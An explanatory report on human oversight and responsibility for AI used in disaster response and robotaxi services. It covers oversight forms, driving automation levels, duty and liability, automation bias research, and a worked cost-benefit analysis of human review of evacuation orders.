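# Human oversight and responsibility for AI in disaster response and transport

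## The systems, the parties and the three kinds of responsibility

Emergency agencies and transport companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do alone, such as spotting wildfires, forecasting floods, drafting public warnings, estimating damage from aerial photographs, ranking emergency calls and driving. Human oversight means giving a person the power to approve, watch or override such a system. Responsibility covers what each party must do beforehand to prevent harm, who acted wrongly if harm happens anyway, and who pays. The arrangements look much alike in a county emergency office and in the depot of a company that runs self-driving taxis (robotaxis), as two invented scenes can show.

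In the first, it is two in the morning and a wildfire is moving toward a canyon town. The duty officer of the county emergency agency has a draft evacuation order. A program used camera images and wind forecasts to mark three zones, and wrote the message in English and Spanish. The fire commander is not answering the radio. If the officer waits ten minutes, the fire may close the only road out, but sending an order for the wrong zone would fill that road with several hundred cars ahead of the people who need it.

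In the second, a robotaxi with a passenger aboard reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, as they were in parts of San Francisco during the blackout of December 2025. The car stops, and its software prompts a remote worker in another city to check whether the lights are out and whether the car may cross as it would at a four-way stop. The worker has a few seconds to look at the camera pictures and reply.

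### From the sensor to the human action

Engineers call such systems integrated. Someone has connected sensors, models, other software and a working procedure, often from different suppliers, and the result depends as much on the connections as on the parts.

In the evacuation scene, cameras and weather stations supply the data. A model, a program that makes estimates from data, projects where the fire will go. Other software turns the projection into zones on a map and a draft message. The agency's procedure determines who may send the message, and the officer decides whether to send it. Errors can occur at any of these steps. Smoke may block a camera's view, or the wind reading may be an hour old. The model may underestimate how fast fire climbs a canyon. The drafting tool may attach the right warning to the wrong zone. The procedure may require the consent of a commander whom nobody can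 reach, or the officer may check the English text but not the Spanish. The officer sees only the finished draft and can't tell from it whether the wind data was out of date.

Products on the market follow this pattern. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, surveyed them and found that AI was used mainly to detect hazards, model them and compose messages, while fixed rules or humans still mostly handled delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people. Research prototypes are similar. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes one system that drafts disaster response plans within seconds and leaves a person to validate them.

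The connections between systems deserve as much scrutiny as the models. Jensen and colleagues judged that 62 percent of the products need technical work to connect them to a customer's existing systems, and that about one in five cannot function without another product. Most also need a continuous internet connection, which can be one of the first things lost in a disaster.

The robotaxi's sensors feed a model that identifies lights, vehicles and people. Planning software then chooses a path and, when uncertain, sends a question to a remote worker. Company procedure determines who answers and what that person can see. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, compares this to phoning a friend. Its driving software stays in control while it waits, and keeps using its own sensors after the reply arrives because the scene may have changed. The remote worker's answer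 is therefore one more input to the software, unlike the officer's click, which is the last step before the evacuation order goes out.

That adds places for error. The worker may misjudge a gap on a flat screen, the answer may come late, and the software may discard good advice or follow bad advice. Worse, the software may never send the question because it does not detect anything unusual. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Having people respond to the car's requests offers little protection when the car sends none. Axios's *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) concludes from one emergency that remote supervision has limits when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

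### Who is who

Five roles recur in both settings.

| Role | The evacuation order | The dark junction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the AI system and supplies it | The company behind the fire model and drafting tool | The company that writes the driving software |
| Integrator: combines parts from several suppliers into one working system | A contractor, or the county's own IT staff | The company that fits sensors and computers to a vehicle |
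| Deployer: puts the system to work | The county emergency agency | The fleet operator |
| User: works with the system or relies on it | The duty officer | The remote worker and the passenger |
| Affected person: feels the effect without operating the system | Residents of the canyon | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |

One firm can hold several of these roles. Waymo develops its driving software. It is also an integrator, because it buys vans from the carmaker Zeekr and outfits them with computers and sensors (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). It is the deployer too, because it runs the fleet, though it offers rides both through its own app and in partnership with the ride-hailing company Uber (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). When two companies share the deployer's work, someone has to write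 down which of them does what.

In disaster response the roles tend to scatter. Most products that Jensen and colleagues examined handle a narrow slice of a task, so an agency that wants support for the whole task has to stack several. The work of connecting a product usually falls on the agency's own IT staff or an outside contractor. A county whose staff wire a fire model from one vendor to an alerting platform from another has become an integrator, quite possibly without anyone noticing. It can become a deployer just as quietly. Vendors are adding AI to mapping and notification products that agencies already own, and some of these features need only an administrator to change a setting. An agency that looks for AI only in its new purchases will therefore miss some of what it runs. (European Union law calls the developer a "provider" and attaches particular duties to that word.)

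A party in the table may also be the overseer, the person whose assigned job is to approve, watch or override the system. The duty officer is both user and overseer, but a robotaxi passenger is only a user. A robotaxi's design should therefore not rely on the passenger to catch its mistakes.

### Three forms of oversight

Under human approval, the system's proposed action takes effect only after a person agrees. Engineers and lawyers often call this "human in the loop". In the case of the evacuation order, no message goes out if the officer does nothing. This prevents a mistaken draft from being sent automatically, but it is dangerous when the fire is real and the officer is away from the desk.

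Under human monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A test driver behind the wheel of a self-driving prototype works this way. If the person does nothing, the system carries on.

In the remaining case, nobody watches the system as it acts, though people may design it, set its limits and review its records. Such a system needs a fallback, which is an action it takes when it cannot continue and no person responds, such as stopping in a safe place.

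The form of oversight applies to a particular decision rather than to a whole product. For example, the county's system may scan camera images all night with nobody watching but send an order only with the officer's consent. Describing the whole system as having "a human in the loop" therefore leaves out which decisions need a person's approval.

In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a vehicle's questions or guide it, usually without driving it. Unlike monitoring, it does not involve watching the vehicle continuously. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or some 43 vehicles per agent, far too many for anyone to monitor. The agents answer requests, and the cars drive without a person watching in between. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026)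 reports that in California, where the state regulator collects the numbers, agents helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every hundred rides.

Waymo's system can also use or reject the agent's advice, according to a letter from the company that Futurism quotes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, similarly told a US senator that its remote specialists supply context when a truck requests it and do not operate the vehicle. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the implication that such staff are not driving. He accepts that Waymo's remote staff are not full teleoperators, who steer and brake from afar, but holds that they are drivers "in a very real sense". The software does control the wheels, but if a car waits at a dark junction until a person replies and then crosses, the reply is part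 of why it crossed, so calling the reply "advice" does not settle who was responsible for the crossing.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International divides the work between person and machine into six levels, in its standard J3016:

- Level 0: the person drives; the system at most warns or intervenes for a moment.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the person does the rest.
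- Level 2: the system handles both steering and speed, and the person must supervise throughout.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within its operating limits, and the person must take over when it issues a request.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving within its operating limits and carries out its own fallback, so nobody in the car has to take over.
- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

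Operating limits are the conditions a system was designed and tested for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather; engineers say "operational design domain".

The most important line is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the feature is driver assistance. The person is still driving, even with their hands in their lap, and at Level 2 must monitor the system for the whole trip. From Level 3, the feature is automated driving, and the system drives while it is engaged. Level 3 is awkward because it lets people turn their attention elsewhere and then requires them to pay attention again at short notice. Waymo's service is Level 4, and the remote worker's answer at the dark junction does not change that.

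The levels describe who is meant to do what, not how good the system is. A Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a car park may be far less capable than a Level 2 car on a motorway. A car can also offer features at different levels, so the relevant level is that of the feature in use at the time.

### Duty, blame and liability

People use "responsible" in three senses, and a party can be responsible in one sense but not the others. A duty is what a party must do in advance to prevent harm. Blame is the moral judgment that someone acted wrongly and had a fair chance to act otherwise. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame.

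Suppose a delivery company runs vans with Level 2 driver assistance. The manufacturer met its duty to fit and test a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. A driver tapes over the camera, watches a film and hits a pedestrian. The driver is to blame. In many legal systems the delivery company still owes the pedestrian compensation, even though it had trained the driver and inspected the van that week, because employers must pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. In this case the developer had the duty to provide the camera, the user is to blame and the deployer is liable.

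Few cases are this clear, and even here the driver also had a duty to watch the road. Small changes to the facts would also change the answers. If the camera had missed a sleeping driver because the manufacturer never tested it on people in sunglasses, the manufacturer would have failed in its duty and would share the blame. If a part had failed because of a defect that no reasonable inspection could have caught, somebody might have to pay for the damage even though nobody was to blame. If the driver had taped over the camera and arrived without incident, the driver would be to blame for covering it, but there would be no damage to pay for.

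The distinction is easiest to miss when one firm holds most of the roles. A robotaxi company that builds, owns and runs its cars has the duties of both developer and deployer, and will often be the one to pay. A payment alone does not prove that the company did wrong, though outsiders readily take it as proof because the company holds all these roles.

### How much is already in use

The best count of AI for emergency management covers products on sale. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management in the United States. Fifty-three percent of them serve disaster response, and only 12 percent serve preparation. The count is generous because more than 40 percent of the products are general-purpose tools, such as translation services, that were not designed specifically for emergencies. It also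 doesn't measure how many agencies use the products or how well the products perform. The evidence Jensen and colleagues gathered suggests that most state and local emergency offices are still in the earliest stages of adopting AI.

Robotaxi figures measure actual use. Waymo, the largest provider of paid driverless rides in the United States, completed 1,528,823 of them in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard's account of the regulator's data. Across all its cities, the company was providing more than half a million trips a week in mid-November, according to a spokesperson cited by FutureSearch, up from the 400,000 that Waymo (2026) reported in February. By October it was operating in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), with a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The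 company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, a fleet of that size would have about 470 agents on duty to respond to the vehicles' requests for help.

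## Deciding which decisions a person must keep

With 470 agents for 20,000 cars, nobody can approve every turn a robotaxi makes, and a duty officer can't look at every camera image of a hillside. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions stay with a person. Critical decisions, which can kill people or do serious harm and are hard to reverse, are the obvious candidates, but some of them must be made too quickly for a person to approve. For example, a car that waited for permission to brake for a pedestrian would hit the pedestrian before permission came.

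One way to decide whether a person must keep a decision is to ask what that person would add. Supporters of human oversight say that people catch the machine's errors, cope with situations absent from its training data and can weigh one value against another. They also say that those affected by a decision see it as more legitimate when a human makes it, and that a person can be held accountable for the result. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and they don't all require the same arrangement.

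### Catching errors

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed a task. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second gap was 0.23 on a scale called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

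That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the analysis, shows both outcomes. Its AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the pair 69, so participants introduced more errors than they corrected. On the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the pair 90, because people were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

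These findings apply to human approval because in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The pairs also fell short (by 0.27) on tasks that asked for a choice among fixed options, and approving or rejecting a draft evacuation order is such a choice. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the case for vendors who offer an explanation panel as their answer to concerns about oversight.

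The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

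Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind it included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. With that feedback, human–AI pairs tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse, though neither difference was reliably distinguishable from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with pairs 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

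If Berger and colleagues are right, a robotaxi's remote worker is better placed than a duty officer, because the worker can see within a minute whether the advice got the car through the junction. A duty officer may send only a few evacuation orders in a career and will never learn what would have happened without them.

Few of these experiments resemble a real emergency, and many used students or online crowdworkers. They can't show that a trained officer would make a good system worse, but they do show that nobody should assume the officer would make it better. An agency that relies on a person to catch errors needs to measure how many that person catches.

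### The case for leaving people out

Some decisions leave no time for a person to make them. An earthquake alert works because sensors near the source detect the first faint waves and a message reaches people before the stronger shaking does. Fifty kilometres away, the strong shaking arrives about 15 seconds after the earthquake begins, and detection takes several of those seconds. If an officer spent ten seconds checking the alert, it would come too late to help. Automatic emergency braking has even less time to act. According to a figure Waymo cites, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes.

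People also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. They drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, every required human approval adds delay and a chance of error, and somebody gets hurt who would otherwise have been fine. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to require human approval.

Waymo's crash record is the main evidence. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in five metropolitan areas. The company publishes this comparison with human drivers:

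| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, regardless of fault. It takes the figures for human drivers from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most. Because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate for injuries. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

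The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an outside check on Waymo's safety figures. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read each crash report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own injury figure. The overall result varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Only 64 driverless crashes met the standard, so the city figures are uncertain.

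*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects many of the weak points critics have found in the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects that the cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures partly addresses this, but then the comparison doesn't cover fast roads. Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbags fire in empty cars too. It also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, which empty seats can't explain.

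Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that the software keeps changing, so the accumulated miles describe earlier versions. Koopman would have companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. The second is that there is too little data on deaths. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, and two crashes are too few to support a rate. The company accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes. Koopman estimates that doing so would take around 2 billion miles, more than seven times the present total.

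The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards: Waymo's model of a driver who is always alert, and Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down around a chaotic school drop-off before any child stepped out.

The injury result holds up reasonably well against these objections, but it supports a narrower conclusion about oversight than enthusiasts suppose, because the cars had remote assistance available. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information on the "human babysitting" behind it. The record is good evidence that nobody needs to approve or continuously watch a Waymo car's ordinary driving on city streets. It can't show how the same car would perform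 without remote assistance, and it doesn't apply to other companies, which, as IIHS notes, do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

### Unfamiliar situations, values and legitimacy

During the San Francisco blackout, many Waymo cars froze and jammed junctions. Self-driving cars have also driven into floodwater and through a police operation where officers had their guns drawn. Liu told Zipper that a human would find the situation routine in about 95 percent of the cases where such cars fail or crash. This is one expert's rough estimate, but it suggests that people and machines fail in different situations, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

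The benefit depends on someone noticing that the situation is unfamiliar, and the car may fail to detect this. People can be unprepared too, since no duty officer has rehearsed a disaster without precedent. But a person can still drop the original plan and redefine the problem, for instance by telling residents to shelter in the school when the only road out is on fire.

Unprecedented crises are on a list of work unsuited to AI in SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that a network of European science academies prepared for the European Commission. The list has four entries:

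- moral choices that trade competing interests and rights against each other, as in a pandemic, a drought or a large wildfire;
- decisions that turn on local circumstances, culture and community relations;
- new kinds of crisis, for which no training data exists;
- building trust and keeping up relationships, including between governments that must cooperate.

SAPEA accepts that AI can help to gather information and analyse risks in these areas, but not that it should make the decisions.

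The entries on local circumstances and new crises are based on what AI can do now. SAPEA itself mentions progress in forecasting storms more extreme than those in the training data. An agency that keeps a decision with a person for either reason should test AI's abilities again when the tools improve.

The entry on moral choices is better supported. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons for and against a set of options may not single out one as best, even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose a county has one free fire engine and can send it to a care home or to a hamlet of forty houses. A better model would forecast the losses at each place more accurately, but it would not settle how to weigh one against the other.

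But a duty officer has no special authority over that question either. The county board could debate it in public, hear from both communities and adopt a rule, which an officer or even a program could then apply. A conflict of values is a reason for people to decide, but they can often decide better months in advance than at the moment of approval.

Legitimacy also depends on a person making the decision. SAPEA doubts that AI has a mandate to make or even support such decisions, and observes that AI cannot take part in the democratic deliberation by which people settle conflicts of value. Residents can question an officer at a public meeting and vote out the board. European data protection law reflects the same concern by giving people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Token approval does little for legitimacy, because an officer who approves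 every draft within two seconds signs the orders without deciding on them.

### Meaningful human control

The remaining reason for oversight is that someone must be able to answer for the result, which Kozlovski describes as being in a position to explain or justify what happened. Putting a person next to the machine does not guarantee this. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note that an operator can be "in the loop" and still have too little information or too few options to influence anything that matters. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and set two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

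Tracking means that the system, including its people and procedures as well as its software, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If the facts or the reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change too. The philosophers illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly on its test pictures, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An evacuation tool that found people by their phone signals would have the same fault. It would look accurate until a fire approached a campsite without reception, where it would miss the people staying there.

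Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know the fire model's limits but assume the county is responsible for its use, while the officers accept that they are responsible but overrate the model. Then nobody meets the condition, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Naming someone afterwards does not close the gap. Kozlovski applies this to the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, arguing that designating the safety driver as responsible would not have been enough unless the driver had suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

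Neither condition requires a person to be present at the moment of action, which answers much of the case for leaving people out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of collision avoidance in aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it. Their responsibility lies partly in checking beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and for that they depend on its designers and inspectors. Building separate lanes so that automated cars never meet cyclists can also be a form of control. By the same reasoning, an earthquake alert that no officer approves can be under meaningful human control if people chose its trigger level, understood how often it would give a false alarm and accept responsibility for both.

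The account has limits as a guide. A person can be fully in control and still have bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack. The two conditions also do not settle whose reasons count when a passenger is in a hurry and a cyclist is in the way. Kozlovski objects that when the reasons do not favour one option, a designer told to make the system follow them still does not know what to build.

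Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the theory into something engineers could use. One of their requirements is that a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. Another is that designers should set moral operating limits (a "moral operational design domain"), which consider what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.

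SAPEA recommends the same idea for crisis management. In the canyon county, it would leave a program only the tasks that it can do and that the county thinks it should do. The county could decide that a program should not rank households for rescue by their expected chance of survival, even if it can. Someone ought to warn residents in every language they speak, but the drafting tool may handle some of those languages badly, so a person has to write those warnings. SAPEA found no evidence yet on what level of human control suits which use in a crisis, so each agency has to work out for itself how closely people should control the tasks left to the program.

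### A procedure

The first step is to list individual decisions and note what happens if nobody acts on each one. Each entry should be about as specific as "Send an evacuation order to zone 3", because "Use AI for wildfire response" is too broad to assess. Five questions then apply to each decision.

1. **Can someone undo it?** If a person can reverse the action before it does serious harm, the system can usually act first, with a person watching or checking its records later.
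2. **How much time is there?** Compare the time before delay causes harm with the time a proper review takes, including the time to reach the reviewer. If the review takes longer, people have to exercise their control in advance, through trigger levels, operating limits and a fallback.
3. **Is the situation familiar?** Find out how anyone would know that conditions had left the range in which the developer tested the system. Outside that range, the decision should pass to a person or the fallback should take over.
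4. **Do values conflict?** If the choice sets one group's interests against another's, someone with the authority to make that choice should make it, and should do so beforehand if time will be short.
5. **How often is each of them wrong?** Measure the system, the person, and the two together on the same cases. The results for the pair matter most and are the easiest to forget.

In the invented canyon county, the answers might come out like this:

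| Decision | What settles it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mark possible smoke in camera images | A false mark costs a dispatcher one minute | The system acts; staff check a sample every week |
| Sound the siren at a creekside campsite when the water gauge jumps | The flood arrives in four minutes; reaching the officer takes six | The system acts; the county sets the trigger level and answers for it |
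| Send an evacuation order | Hard to reverse; about ten minutes available | Human approval, if the error rates justify it, with a deputy on call |
| Send the only free fire engine to one of two settlements | One community's safety against another's | The fire commander decides, under a rule that the county board adopted |

Two of these four critical or near-critical decisions could lead to deaths within minutes. The siren gets no approval step, but the evacuation order may get one because it leaves more time for a decision.

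### When review is worth its cost

For the evacuation order, the fifth question needs numbers. Review helps when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M + D

Here p is the share of the system's drafts that are wrong, d is the share of those that the officer catches, and L is the loss each time a wrong draft goes out. f is the share of correct drafts that the officer rejects, M is the loss from each such rejection, and D is the average loss per draft from the delay that review adds. The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes.

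Suppose the county tries the tool on 1,000 drafts from drills, past fires and live use. The officer catches 60 percent of the wrong drafts and rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. Letting a wrong draft through or rejecting a correct one causes 10 units of harm. If the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, the officer stops 60 of the 100 wrong drafts, which prevents 600 units of harm. The officer also blocks 45 of the 900 correct drafts, which causes 450 units. Review therefore prevents a net 150 units of harm, or 0.15 per draft, before counting delay. If waiting for the officer causes more than 0.15 units of harm per draft, review does more harm than good.

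If the developer improves the tool until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same officer stops 12 bad drafts, saving 120 units, and blocks 49 good ones, losing 490. Review then causes a net loss of 0.37 units per draft, again not counting delay. The officer is no worse than before, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to block by mistake. With these figures, review does more harm than good once the tool's error rate falls below about 7.7 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when the AI was better than the person.

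The county could also keep the review but have the officer reject fewer correct drafts. At a 2 percent error rate, review breaks even if the officer wrongly rejects about 1.2 percent of correct drafts instead of 5 percent. If an order to the wrong zone does five times as much harm as a blocked good one (L = 50, M = 10), review gains 0.11 per draft even at a 2 percent error rate.

The officer could instead review only the drafts the tool flags as uncertain. If the tool flags a tenth of its drafts, and 11 percent of those are wrong, against 1 percent of the rest, the overall error rate is still 2 percent. Reviewing the flagged drafts then gains about 0.2 per draft, while reviewing the others loses more than 0.4. This works only if the tool's flags are a good guide to its errors, which the county would also have to test.

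The formula's inputs vary, although it treats them as fixed. People who see few errors tend to stop looking for them (automation bias), so d may fall as the tool improves. An average of 2 percent can also hide a much higher rate in winds that nobody has recorded before, when the order matters most. The formula also doesn't account for an officer who repairs a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it, or for a software fault that produces the same mistake in every county that bought the tool.

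The calculation leaves out legitimacy and answerability. A county board may want a named officer to answer for every evacuation order, even at a calculated loss of 0.37 per draft. That is a defensible choice, but the board should see the figure before making it, because residents will bear the loss.

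## Making sure the person can catch the system's errors

The county assumed in its calculation that the duty officer catches 60 percent of the wrong drafts. An officer who catches that many in a trial may catch far fewer after two quiet years. Psychologists learned why by studying pilots and plant operators, long before people began overseeing AI.

### Why overseers miss errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and flight decks, set out most of the reasons people struggle to catch an automated system's errors. Designers automate what they can because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation fails, which gets harder as the system improves.

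Attention is the first thing to fade when a person monitors an automated system. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Watching a self-driving prototype on a quiet road is that kind of task, and the test driver in the 2018 Tempe crash was looking away from the road. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

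When a system is usually right, checking it also starts to seem pointless. The result is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer doesn't notice that a draft order leaves out a trailer park. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the officer sends an order for zone 2 even though a camera picture on the next screen shows flames in zone 3.

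People who aren't doing the work lose track of what is going on, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An officer called at two in the morning has no time for this and has to decide from whatever is on the screen. The officer depends more on the draft when there is less time to decide.

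Skills decay more slowly, over months and years. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have lost the skill to do the job, yet has to take over when something unusual is happening and the work demands more skill than normal. The first people to oversee a new system can draw on years of doing the job by hand, which their successors won't have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

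If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, no amount of training will let the person check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Automation bias in experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

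The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed on average that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94, yet they often didn't check the gauge when it failed.

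The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aid was worth having if every event matters equally, but not if the six events it missed were the ones that killed people.

These were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake. But Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that airline pilots did much the same in a simulator trial. Nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. Afterwards they said that the message alone would not have been enough to act on.

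*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7 percent of the time its wrong advice overturned an estimate that the expert had got right. This is lower than Skitka's 65 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Skitka's is a share of the wrong instructions only. A time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their own unaided judgment relied on the AI less.

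People also reject correct advice from AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias appeared in 3.9 percent of cases in one sample and 9.0 percent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If an agency trains its officers only to distrust the system, they may therefore block more evacuation orders that should go out.

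### How long a driver needs

The designers of a Level 3 car must decide how many seconds of warning to give drivers before they have to take over.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one set of 520 cases they cite, drawn from many studies, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, a car travels about 20 metres in the shortest of those times and nearly 600 in the longest. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

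Warnings timed for the average driver come too late for slow drivers, some of whom take much longer than average to respond. Very early warnings are also a problem, because drivers may take them for false alarms. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer. This is still a proposal, and it depends on the car's predictions being accurate.

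A driver can also still be in danger after touching the brake. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars were Level 2, and drivers of such cars often take over unprompted. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision (the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

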